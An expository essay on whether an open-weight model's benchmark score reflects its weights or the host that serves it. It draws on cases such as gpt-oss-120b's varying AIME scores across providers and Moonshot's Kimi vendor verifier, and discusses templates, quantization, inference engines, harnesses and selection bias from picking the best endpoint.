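# Whether an open model's benchmark score belongs to its weights or to its deployment

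## What a benchmark score of an open model depends on

An open-weight model is a model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Developers usually announce such a model with its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Many users don't run the weights themselves but send requests over the internet to a host, a company that serves the model. A popular model may have fifteen hosts, and each chooses its own hardware, software and settings. An endpoint is one model as one host serves it under one configuration at a given time. The same weights are therefore available at many endpoints, and their score on the same benchmark can differ between them.

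That leaves open which score is the model's own. The choice matters when someone tries to reproduce a published score, compares an open model with a closed one, or bases a safety assessment on a score.

### One model at eleven hosts

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with 117 billion parameters, on 5 August 2025. Within ten days the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had tested it at eleven hosts on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 competition problems with whole-number answers. It did 32 runs at each host, using the model's "high" reasoning setting. Willison (2025) recorded the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, and recorded them again on 20 August, after some hosts had repaired their endpoints.

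| Host | 15 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

Counted in problems, the first set of results runs from 28 right out of 30 down to 11.

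Only Azure's low score has a confirmed cause. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft wrote that Azure had been running old versions of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Those versions ignored the reasoning-effort parameter, so every request defaulted to medium. Azure's score is consistent with this explanation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model scores 92.5% on the same exam at high effort and 80.0% at medium. Azure's endpoint seems to have run the weights properly, but at a setting nobody had requested.

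Amazon gave no explanation at the time, though there are signs of a similar fault. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that Amazon's service, Bedrock, also trailed the leading host by 6.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 hard science questions. By OpenAI's figures, reducing effort from high to medium lowers the score on that test by 7.0 points. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that Bedrock did not receive the correct effort setting from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, and performed the same at all three levels. Artificial Analysis may not have reached Bedrock through OpenRouter, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

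The 36.7% needs more caution because CompactifAI may have served a compressed model. CompactifAI belongs to Multiverse Computing, which sells compressed versions of open models, and Willison thought compression was part of the explanation. Nobody at the company confirmed this. The company's launch notice, *New OpenAI Models Available Now on CompactifAI API* (2025), does not describe the endpoint as compressed. Its catalogue, *CompactifAI·Inference API*, offers both "Original and Slim" models and lists gpt-oss-120b without the Slim label. TechRadar's *Rewriting the blueprint not removing bricks* reports that a compressed derivative of gpt-oss-120b exists under a separate name, HyperNova 60B, and needs 32 GB of memory, compared with 61 GB for the original. If CompactifAI was serving a similar derivative in August 2025, its score belongs to a different set of weights, and the range for the same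 weights shrinks to 80.0–93.3%.

The ranking of the hosts has also changed. In late 2026, using a different mix of tests, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* puts Amazon at 104% of a reference endpoint's score, Azure at 97% and Google Vertex at 78%.

### From the weights to the score

A model's weights are a large collection of numbers, and it takes several steps to get from them to a graded answer on an AIME problem. A change at any of these steps can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

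The benchmark problem first goes into a chat template, which joins the messages of a conversation into one text and marks who is speaking. If the template differs from the format used in training, the model may answer worse. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own format, harmony, and describes using it correctly as critical to getting the model's best capabilities. Even the official template may not match this format. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists differences between the template shipped with the weights and OpenAI's published specification, mostly involving tool calls.

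The reasoning setting for gpt-oss is a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: high". If the line is missing or wrong, the model writes a shorter or longer chain of thought than intended, and a shorter one lowers accuracy on hard problems. On AIME 2025, the model scores 50.4%, 80.0% and 92.5% at the low, medium and high settings.

A score also depends on the number format of the weights. A host can store the weights or compute with them in fewer bits than the developer released them in, which is called quantization. The coarser numbers slightly shift the probability of every possible next word. (A low bit count doesn't always mean the host changed the weights, since OpenAI itself released most of the gpt-oss weights at about four bits each.) The effect on scores is uneven. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared the 16-bit Qwen3-14B with a 4-bit version. Their scores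 differed by less than one point on general knowledge and school mathematics, but the 4-bit version lost three points on programming. With another model, Mistral-7B, the 4-bit version scored higher on all three tests, by as much as 4.9 points. Verma treats those gains as noise. If they are, the three-point loss, which amounts to five problems out of 164, could be noise too.

The inference engine is the program that does the model's arithmetic. Engines add the same numbers in different orders and round along the way, which can swap two nearly tied candidates for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and everything after that token may then differ. To isolate the engine's effect, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on five engines and a reference implementation, keeping the weights, 16-bit precision, prompts and graphics card the same and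 always choosing the most likely token. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, scored 78.47% on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems in the reference implementation and 61.87% on the engine Ollama. Qwen3 30B's scores on the same benchmark varied by only 0.09 points. Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to rounding and partly to defaults that an engine applies to the token probabilities, which a careful operator can correct. Operators can also change an engine's own settings. For speed on certain AMD accelerators, vLLM's *GPT OSS* guide suggests a particular attention routine and a 4-bit setting for data that the processors exchange.

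Sampling settings govern how the engine picks a token from the probabilities. At temperature 0 it picks the most likely token, while at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often, so the model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. An evaluator who leaves these settings blank gets the software's defaults. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) studied three models under five frameworks and attributed roughly 39% of the variability users would see under default settings to the framework, and the rest to sampling noise and differing defaults.

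The output limit is the largest number of tokens that the endpoint will return for one request, and a model that reaches it before finishing its reasoning gives no answer. Verma varied only this limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256, and 93.18% with 1,024, which cut off only 0.2% of responses. An eight-token limit is artificially low, but real hosts also cut answers short. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond and that several hosts allow fewer. Some hosts also stopped responses before they reached the advertised limit.

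When a task lets the model use tools, the score also depends on the server's tool-call parser. The model writes its request to run a program or search a file as text, and the parser converts that text into a structured command. If the parser misreads the text, the tool never runs and the model has to continue without the result. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on a tool-calling test where its reference deployment scored 37%.

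Finally, the score depends on the program that marks the responses. It has to find the final answer in each response and compare it with the key, and it can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form or pick up a number from the middle of the working. Verma applied three plausible extraction rules to the same set of Qwen3-8B responses to GSM8K. Taking the last number in the response gave 90.37%, taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for phrases like "answer is" gave 54.59%.

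### Weights, deployment and harness

These steps fall into two groups. The deployment is everything between the weights and the answer: hardware, number format, inference software, chat template, parsers, limits and default settings. The harness is the evaluator's own software, meaning the prompts, the tools on offer, the agent program if there is one, the retries and the scoring. Write w for the weights, d for the deployment and h for the harness. For a benchmark of N questions, let pᵢ(w, d, h) be the probability that question i ends up marked correct. The score is then the expected share correct:

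S(w, d, h) = (1/N) · [p₁(w, d, h) + p₂(w, d, h) + … + p_N(w, d, h)]

A single run gives only an estimate of S. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, the average scores were between 74% and 80%, and repeated runs of the same set-up varied about as much.

S varies with both the deployment d and the harness h, so the formula gives no number for w alone. With w and h as in the August 2025 comparison, S at Azure's endpoint was about 80% before the repair and about 93% after it. With w and d fixed, Verma's extraction rules changed S by almost 36 points. "The model's score" is therefore undefined until somebody fixes d and h or states a rule for summarising over them.

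Changing the engine affects models' rankings less than their scores, but it can still change the rankings. Pape and colleagues found that models kept the same order as in the reference implementation in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was the engine LMDeploy on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by 35.86% to 33.33% in the reference implementation but trailed it by 35.35% to 35.86% on LMDeploy, a margin of one question out of 198.

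An evaluator also cannot measure the effect of d once and subtract it everywhere, because d and h interact. On a sample of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Verma got 77.20% by applying the chat template and letting the model write out its answer. Skipping the template and comparing the probabilities of the answer choices gave 75.80%. Applying the template but reading the probability of an answer letter at the first position gave 21.10%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the letter did not reliably come first under that template. The size of the interaction also depends on w, since a similar mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6.

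Harness effects can be as large as any in the hosts' results. OpenAI published a score of 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while the benchmark's public leaderboard lists it at 26%. In *In harmony with gpt-oss*, Mavrin (2026) found in the leaderboard logs that the model had made 860 calls to a file-editing tool that the harness did not provide. With the missing tools in place and messages in the harmony format, Mavrin scored 60.4% with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, against 60.7% published. Harness effects also occur with closed models. Epoch AI reports that changing only the agent program moves GPT-5's score on the same benchmark by up to 11 points. Open models differ in that anyone may supply d. Whose score counts is a question about d, so any comparison meant to answer it must keep h the same.

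Separating the harness from the deployment takes some care. A harness can request high effort, a given temperature or 64,000 tokens of output, and the endpoint may or may not apply these settings. The request is part of h and the endpoint's handling of it is part of d, so Azure's fault belongs to the deployment. If the two set different limits on output length, the lower one applies. Mavrin's repair changed both the harness, by supplying the tools, and the deployment, by avoiding the server's usual conversion of messages. The published result combines these changes, so it does not show how much each contributed.

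With h fixed, the model's own score could still be defined in three ways. The reference score is S(w, d, h) with d set to a deployment that follows the developer's published recipe. The highest attained score is the largest S(w, d, h) over all tested deployments. The typical hosted score is an average of S(w, d, h) over the endpoints that people actually use, under a stated way of averaging. The way of averaging affects the score. Across the eleven hosts of 15 August 2025, the unweighted mean is 85.1% and the median is 93.3%.

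## The case that the score belongs to the weights

On this view, a benchmark score describes the weights, and a host can only run them well or badly. One version of the view takes the reference deployment's score as the weights' score, and the other takes the highest score any deployment has attained.

### Moonshot's line between the model and its serving

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi models, has built a testing programme on the first version of this argument. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users kept reporting odd benchmark scores after the company released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model. Moonshot found that wrong sampling settings explained a significant portion of the cases. It then changed its first-party API, which it runs itself, to require a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons before answering.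 (A top-p of 0.95 limits the choice of each token to the most likely candidates that together hold 95% of the probability.) The API also began to check that client programs send the model's earlier reasoning back correctly.

Some anomalies came from hosts rather than users' settings. On a test that Moonshot calls LiveBenchmark, a third-party API produced starkly different results from Moonshot's own, and when Moonshot tested more hosts, it found that such differences were widespread. It gave no figures for either finding, so it is unclear how many of the odd scores came from users' settings and how many from hosts' faults. Moonshot argued that trust in open models will collapse if users cannot tell "model capability defects" from "engineering implementation deviations".

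The Kimi Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot open-sourced with its model Kimi K2.6, lets anyone test an endpoint for such deviations. It first checks that the endpoint enforces the right sampling settings, and runs the benchmarks only if it does. Each benchmark targets a different kind of fault. OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, takes five minutes and shows whether image input works at all, while MMMU Pro uses more varied images to check how the host prepares them. AIME 2025 requires very long answers, which expose memory faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. A tool-calling test checks whether the model calls tools at the right moments and in a valid format. SWE-bench tests whole programming tasks, but Moonshot did not publish this part because it depends on a separate sandbox. A full run took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 processors each.

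Moonshot also publishes its own API's scores with the settings behind them. On AIME 2025 the API scores 98.4%, averaged over 32 runs, with an output limit of 98,304 tokens. If another endpoint runs the same weights on the same questions with the same settings and scores far lower, the shortfall has to come from its deployment. In the notation used above, with d* for the reference deployment:

S(w, d, h) = S(w, d*, h) + [S(w, d, h) − S(w, d*, h)]

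The first term on the right is the model's score, and the bracket is the host's deviation from it. If the repaired endpoint is the reference, Azure's August 2025 score of 80.0% for gpt-oss-120b splits into 93.3% for the model and −13.3 points for the host. Artificial Analysis applies the same idea when it reports each host's result as a percentage of a reference endpoint's.

Fireworks, which hosts open models, reports in *The Benchmark Gap* that its deployment of Kimi K2.5 matched Moonshot's API across the verifier's tests. Fireworks still saw unstable output when the model reasoned and called tools in the same task, and it attributed this to the model. A host has a motive to blame the weights, but anyone can test the claim by checking whether the reference deployment shows the same instability.

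### The argument from repairs

Published weights never change, so somebody who downloads the same file in five years will have the same model. Endpoints change often, and their scores change with them. If the endpoint's score were the model's score, gpt-oss-120b would have become much better at competition mathematics on Azure between 15 and 20 August 2025, even though its weights stayed the same.

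Kimi K2 is a more extreme case. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the model through an early form of Moonshot's verifier, which sends 4,000 requests and counts valid tool calls. The model produced 1,286 on Moonshot's API and 218 on vLLM. The engineer found that vLLM was leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool. The chat template also turned empty messages into stray text, and vLLM's parser discarded calls whose labels didn't match the official format. After repairs to the template, vLLM produced 1,007 valid calls (the article also gives this figure as 971). The count rose more than fourfold, but it would be odd to conclude that Kimi K2 had become that much better at calling tools.

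The repaired endpoint also matched Moonshot's much more closely. The verifier measures how well two endpoints agree on which requests call for a tool, with 100% being perfect agreement. The repaired vLLM endpoint scored 83.57%. Moonshot's own API averaged 84% when compared with itself in repeated runs, because sampling makes the model's choices vary. On this measure, almost no difference remained between the two deployments. Such convergence is the best evidence for the first version, because when separate teams fix their faults and get the same result, the natural explanation is the weights they share. But deployments don't always converge. Groq and Azure both caught up with the leading hosts of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, while Amazon slipped further behind.

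Server errors unrelated to the model can lower a hosted score. When Epoch AI compared hosts, it retried each failed request up to three times and marked the answer wrong if it still failed. Several hosts of the model GLM-4.6 lost points this way because they rejected requests under load. For its own published scores, Epoch clears such errors before reporting a result, except in pathological cases. When Fireworks launched Kimi K2.5, its overloaded gateway returned empty answers labelled as successes, so client programs had no signal to retry. An evaluator testing the model then could easily have recorded the blanks as wrong answers.

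Hosting problems affect new models most. Epoch found that hosts served GLM-4.6, which was recent at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and noted that launch bugs usually disappear over time. But evaluators want results in the first days after a release. A hosted score from that period partly depends on how many bugs the hosts have fixed so far, and people may keep citing it long after the rest are fixed.

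One can accept all of this and still object that the reference score isn't a property of the weights alone, because S(w, d, h) has no value until somebody chooses d, even for the reference deployment. The best answer is that the choice of d* isn't arbitrary. Developers train a model on a particular message format, and some train it for a particular number format. A deployment that departs from these runs the weights under conditions they weren't trained for. The template that vLLM mishandled, for example, wasn't an arbitrary choice, because without the opening marker the model had no signal that its turn had begun. This answer works well for formats but less well for settings such as the output limit, where training doesn't determine one correct value.

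### Developers as judges of their own models

A developer that defines the reference sets the standard by which others judge its model, and it may have money at stake. Moonshot sells access to Kimi in competition with the hosts it tests. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the verifier as a way to choose hosts on performance as well as cost and speed, and also promotes the company's own API. Moonshot's 2026 licence for Kimi K3 requires a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to have a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. It exempts use through "certified inference partners". These facts give Moonshot reasons to care how other hosts perform in its tests, but they don't show that it has biased a test.

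According to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the older tool-calling test has no answer key and treats the choices of Moonshot's own API as correct. For every other endpoint, it computes precision P, the share of the endpoint's tool calls that Moonshot's API also made, and recall R, the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the endpoint also made. The agreement score is 2PR/(P + R), so an endpoint that chose better than Moonshot's API would lose marks. Moonshot allowed for randomness by setting the pass mark a little below its own API's agreement with itself, at 80% for the September version of Kimi K2 and 73% for K2 Thinking, where self-agreement averaged 76%. In November 2025 Groq scored 69.52% on the September model and failed, although all 1,042 of its calls were valid. It had called tools less often than Moonshot's API, and the test cannot show which was right. The newer verifier is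 better in this respect because AIME and the image benchmarks have answer keys that don't depend on Moonshot.

The first-party API also contains more than the weights. After the repairs, 318 of the 1,325 tool calls on vLLM were still invalid, some because the model called tools that the current request did not offer. vLLM's engineer describes this as a known hallucination of the model. Moonshot's API prevents it with the Enforcer, a component that restricts the model to tokens that fit the tools offered. By Moonshot's distinction, this looks like a defect of the model that the reference deployment hides. Moonshot is open about the Enforcer, treats the rate of valid calls as a measure of engineering, and advises hosts to add similar constraints. But a benchmark score from the first-party API includes the Enforcer's benefit, so a reader who attributes that score to the weights overestimates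 them. Whether the reference should include such components is a separate dispute.

The main safeguard against a self-serving reference is that outsiders can rerun a published recipe. The open-source toolkit EvalScope already includes two of Moonshot's checks. *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* tests whether an endpoint rejects the wrong sampling values, and *K2-Vendor-Verifier* replays the tool-calling prompts. The replay compares a host's answers with Moonshot's recorded ones, so it checks only the host. To check Moonshot, an outsider has to run the weights on a benchmark with an independent answer key.

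For some developers this kind of check has already taken place. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of them. Four of the eight have open weights:

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
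| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

Mistral had published no score for its model, so Epoch used one from an evaluator that Mistral endorsed. The results are evidence against large exaggerations but provide little evidence about small ones, because with standard errors of this size the test would only have flagged gaps of more than about five or six points.

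Reproducing a score also requires knowing the full evaluation settings. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings, but could not identify them exactly because published scores often come without the prompt and temperature.

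A successful rerun confirms that the recipe produces the score, but not that the recipe was a fair choice. This matters less than it may seem when everyone can copy the settings, because a setting that raises the developer's score will raise other users' results too, but it is a bigger problem when the developer's setup contains parts that nobody else can obtain.

### The highest score any setup has reached

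The second version treats the developer's recipe for running the weights as one candidate among others, so if an outsider finds a better recipe, its result counts.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this rule in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. According to its *FAQ*, the index should capture a broad, underlying capability, somewhat as an IQ test does. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes the method, which covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. When a model has several results on a benchmark from different hosts or reasoning settings, Epoch keeps the highest to capture "the upper end of each model's capabilities". It does not pool versions of a model released on different days.

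An open licence lets users change hosts, or rent hardware and run the model themselves, so a bad host limits what its own customers get but not what the weights can do elsewhere. A high score is also stronger evidence about the weights than a low one. If a setup solves 28 of 30 AIME problems run after run, the weights can support that level of performance. If another setup solves 11, the weights may be fine, and the cause could be a wrong template, a short output limit or many other problems. The highest score also matters to people who test models for dangerous capabilities, because a malicious user would not settle for a poor host.

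The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) defend a similar idea of capability in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A run doesn't test that condition if the host cuts off the answer halfway or discards a valid tool call, because the model didn't get to finish its attempt. And since success must be reliable, even a single record-setting run doesn't establish a capability.

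The highest attained score can rise whenever somebody tries a better setup, even though the weights stay the same. It is therefore an estimate of the best score the weights could reach in any deployment, which nobody can observe. An incomplete search biases the estimate downward, and luck biases it upward, as the next part shows.

Taking the maximum over "any setup" also requires a rule about whether voting counts. Nothing in the definition of a deployment prevents a host from generating a hundred answers and returning the most common one, which often raises scores on questions with a single right answer. Epoch looked for signs that developers had inflated their GPQA scores this way and found none. But without such a rule, adding machinery around the model can still raise the score.

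Epoch takes the highest score separately for each benchmark. The best mathematics result may come from one host and the best programming result from another, so the combined profile may not match any endpoint a user could choose. That is acceptable for an index of underlying capability, but it would be a poor guide to what a user will get from a single service.

### How much luck a maximum adds

Suppose ten endpoints run the same weights equally well, and each would average 75% on a benchmark over many runs. An evaluator runs the benchmark once at each endpoint, with a standard error of 2 points, and reports the highest result. If the result at endpoint i is 75 + 2Zᵢ, where the Zᵢ are independent standard normal draws, the highest result is 75 plus twice the largest of the ten draws.

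The chance that one draw is below z is Φ(z), the standard normal distribution function, so the chance that all ten are below z is Φ(z)¹⁰. The mean of the largest draw under this distribution is 1.54. The expected highest result is therefore

75 + 2 × 1.54 ≈ 78.1

The reported score will be about 3 points too high on average, even though nobody made a mistake and every measurement was unbiased. There is an 82% chance that it will be at least 2 points too high.

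Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In decision analysis, people estimate the value of several options and choose the one that looks best, and the paper showed that the chosen option tends to disappoint even if each estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard errors, and with 30 by about two (*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*). The table gives the expected excess in points for endpoints of equal quality, assuming that a single run has a standard error of 2 points and that the evaluator averages several runs at each endpoint before choosing.

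| Endpoints | 1 run each | 4 runs each | 16 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A model with many hosts thus gets a larger bonus than an equally good model with few.

The bias shrinks when the endpoints' true scores differ, because the best endpoint then gets the highest measured score more often. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If the gap between neighbours is one standard error, the excess falls to 0.54 standard errors, and the evaluator picks the best option 73% of the time. If the gap is two standard errors, the excess falls to 0.21 standard errors, and the evaluator picks the best option 92% of the time. For endpoints measured with a standard error of 2 points, the excesses are about 1.1 and 0.4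 points.

Epoch's rule is safer for reasoning settings than for hosts. The AIME 2025 scores of gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort are so far apart that luck has almost no influence on which is highest. When several hosts all run the weights properly, luck alone determines which of them scores highest.

On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, a model's score would have a standard error of 2 points between runs if the model had an even chance on 63 questions and always gave the same answer to the rest. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the noise in a score into two parts. One comes from the model's varying answers to the same question, and the other from the choice of questions. Only the first contributes to the bias from choosing the highest of ten endpoints' scores, because all ten answer the same questions and their scores rise together if those questions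 happen to suit the model. Epoch's standard errors of 2 to 3 points on GPQA Diamond probably consist mostly of question noise, since Epoch runs most models 16 times on that benchmark, so using them would overstate the bias.

Public leaderboards show direct evidence of the winner's curse among competing entries, but not among hosts of one model. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks in half, picked the leader on one half and scored it again on the other. The average gap between the two scores was 2.38 points. The bias on the full leaderboards should be smaller by a factor of about 1.4, or roughly 1.7 points, because they have twice as many tasks. Their estimates for the individual full benchmarks range from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 tasks. This bias comes from the choice of tasks, which hosts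 of the same model share, so these figures don't measure the size of the problem for hosts.

The remedy that takes the fewest runs is to run the winner again and report only the new result. In the example, the fresh run has an expected score of 75%, which is the correct value. Averaging it with the old result would keep half the bias, and reporting the better of the two would make the bias worse. Sixteen fresh runs of the winner would remove the selection bias and bring the standard error down to 0.5 points, for a total of 26 runs. Running all ten endpoints sixteen times from the start would take 160 runs and still leave a bias of 0.8 points. The fresh result describes only the endpoint the evaluator picked, so if the endpoints differ and the evaluator picked the wrong one, the result will be a little below the best available score.

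Rerunning the same questions is not enough if the evaluator tuned the deployment on them, for instance by trying temperatures until the score went up, because the chosen setting may suit those particular questions. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend fixing the list of candidate settings first, then choosing among them on one part of a fresh set of questions and scoring them on another. They recommend averaging the results over many such splits. In their experiments with eleven open-weight models, this procedure sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned setup beat the default.

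Running the benchmark more times before choosing an endpoint also reduces the excess, but halving it takes four times as many runs, because it falls with the square root of their number. Xu and colleagues find that halving the inflation of a leaderboard's top score likewise takes about four times as many tasks. The evaluator can also move every endpoint's score towards the group average before looking for the highest, and move it further when the measurements are noisy. This works well for hosts of similar quality, but a badly broken endpoint would distort the average, so the evaluator has to remove it first.

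Epoch's sixteen runs on GPQA Diamond and its mock AIME keep the problem small for the scores it measures itself. But much of the index uses results from outside leaderboards and developers, and Epoch acknowledges that it knows less about how they produced them. If one of those results was the best of several attempts, Epoch's own runs can't correct it unless they repeat that measurement.

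## The case that the score belongs to the deployed endpoint

An evaluator who tests an open model through a host sends questions to an internet address and gets text back, and the host controls everything in between, including the weights. The score is direct evidence about the endpoint, but it is evidence about the weights only if the host loaded the developer's published file and ran it properly, and the evaluator usually can't confirm either. On this view, the benchmark measures a service, so evaluators should report the score under the service's name.

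### The model as a service

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, give the view an explicit definition. They describe a hosted open-weight model as a "service object" with eight parts:

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Here S stands for the service, whereas in the earlier formula it stood for the score. The right-hand column of the table adds an explanation of how each part could affect a benchmark score.

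| Symbol | Meaning | Effect on a score |
|---|---|---|
| v | Model variant or checkpoint label | A "thinking" variant answers differently from an "instruct" variant |
| p | Host | Includes choices the definition doesn't list separately, such as number format |
| π | Protocol surface: the request formats and features the endpoint supports | The endpoint may ignore or reject a setting |
| W | Effective context policy: how much text fits in one request | A long question may not fit |
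| C | Price schedule | None |
| L | Distribution of response times and generation speeds | Slow answers may time out |
| R | Reliability, and how well client programs can recover from errors | Failed requests may count as wrong answers |
| t | Time of measurement | The host may have changed any of the above |

Changing any part makes a different service. Azure's gpt-oss-120b endpoint therefore became a different service after the August 2025 repair. The repair shows that the weights could do better, but customers who used the endpoint before then still got their answers from the service that scored 80%.

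Li and colleagues also separate three levels at which people use a model's name. A checkpoint-level claim is about the exact weights the developer released, and it requires evidence that the host is running them. A variant-level claim is about a named version, such as an instruction-following, reasoning or dated release. The family level groups related variants, and Li and colleagues use it only for summary statistics. Their family "DeepSeek-V3/R1" combines four releases, including the general model V3 and the reasoning model R1, so a single benchmark score for it would mean very little. A host's catalogue normally supports a variant-level claim at most. To support a checkpoint-level claim, Li and colleagues recommend repeatedly sampling the endpoint and a reference copy on the same prompts and testing whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution.

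Their data cover October to December 2025 and come from AI Ping, a service that listed 29 hosts and recorded about 89% of its requests as coming from inside China. Most hosts charged close to the developer's official price for popular models. Speed varied much more, and the developers' own endpoints weren't always the fastest. Some hosts offered a shorter context window for the same model. Li and colleagues treat context window size as a yes-or-no condition, since an endpoint that can't accept a long document is useless for that task at any price. They also tested request formats at 18 hosts. On average, 12.2 hosts supported OpenAI's format for a given model, but only 3.6 supported Anthropic's. Some endpoints reported success while returning an empty reply or an error message.

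The study did not measure answer quality, and its definition has no symbol for it. Li and colleagues say they can't show that two hosts' answers are equally good, or that the hosts run the same checkpoint. This weakens their most practical result, that choosing hosts by price would have cut the cost of about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B by 37.8%, because some of the saving could have come from worse answers. Several of the authors also work on AI Ping, which routes requests between hosts and benefits from a finding that hosts differ, a conflict they disclose.

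In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) define the quality of a service as q_p(w, c, t), the expected performance of host p with model w on task type c at time t. In tests of six open models, the median rank correlation between a host's price and its accuracy was +0.05, so paying more did not reliably buy better answers. More expensive hosts did tend to respond faster. The correlation between price and response time was −0.61, and it was negative in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

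The subscripts and arguments in q_p(w, c, t) all turned out to matter. One endpoint for Llama-3.3-70B performed close to the others on general knowledge but was severely degraded on multi-step reasoning, so a single discount for that host would have been wrong for at least one of the two tasks. He and colleagues repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round. Each time, they identified the cheapest host that was reliably available and within five points of the best accuracy, and that host changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases over the first interval and in 2 of 18 over the second. Some of these changes occurred because hosts left the market or limited requests, not because their answers got worse. They sent every request through one aggregator from one location, which also makes it hard to say what caused any particular drop. A customer can still find out how well an endpoint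 works without knowing the cause, but this requires a recent measurement of that endpoint on a similar task, and the reference score can't replace it.

### What buyers choose and what they get

Willison, writing as a customer of these hosts, did not want to have to think about differences between them. He noted that even a host's stated quantization may not be enough to predict how well the model will work there. Buyers often choose a model by its published score and only then choose a host, but they receive the host's version of the model. The published score is therefore useful to them only if it predicts how the model will perform on their own endpoint.

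There is no reason to expect every endpoint to lose the same number of points, so published scores can rank services in the wrong order. Suppose model A has a published score of 80% and model B has 77%, but the buyer's host runs A at 72% and B at 76%. A buyer who trusts the published scores will pick the worse service and may never find out. The blogger smitchaudhary argues that users in this position blame the model, which damages trust in open models generally. He compares undisclosed quantization to selling 800 grams of sugar in a bag labelled one kilogram, and proposes naming "model + provider + runtime config" instead of the model alone.

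As a remedy, Willison proposed a conformance suite, a set of test cases that hosts or their customers could run to check an implementation. He saw that randomness makes this difficult, because a correct endpoint doesn't always return the same answer to the same prompt. OpenAI has since added a compatibility test to its gpt-oss code repository. Buyers can use such tests to check an endpoint for certain faults, but they have to run them on every host they are considering.

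OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, began screening hosts for its customers. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) announced "exacto" endpoints for five open models: Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, GLM 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 Coder. Adding ":exacto" to a model's name limited a customer's requests to hosts that were among the best at producing valid tool calls, called tools about as often as other hosts did, and were not frequently blocked by OpenRouter's users for tool calling. OpenRouter judged validity from live traffic by checking whether each call was well-formed, named a tool the customer had offered and matched that tool's specification. Clark reported that hosts differed significantly more on these measures than standard benchmarks suggested.

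The arrangement covered only tool calling, and Clark warned against treating it as a measure of a host's overall quality. Clark also wrote that OpenRouter did not believe any of its hosts had ever lowered quality on purpose. OpenRouter has a stake in this, because it depends on those hosts and sells the service of choosing between them.

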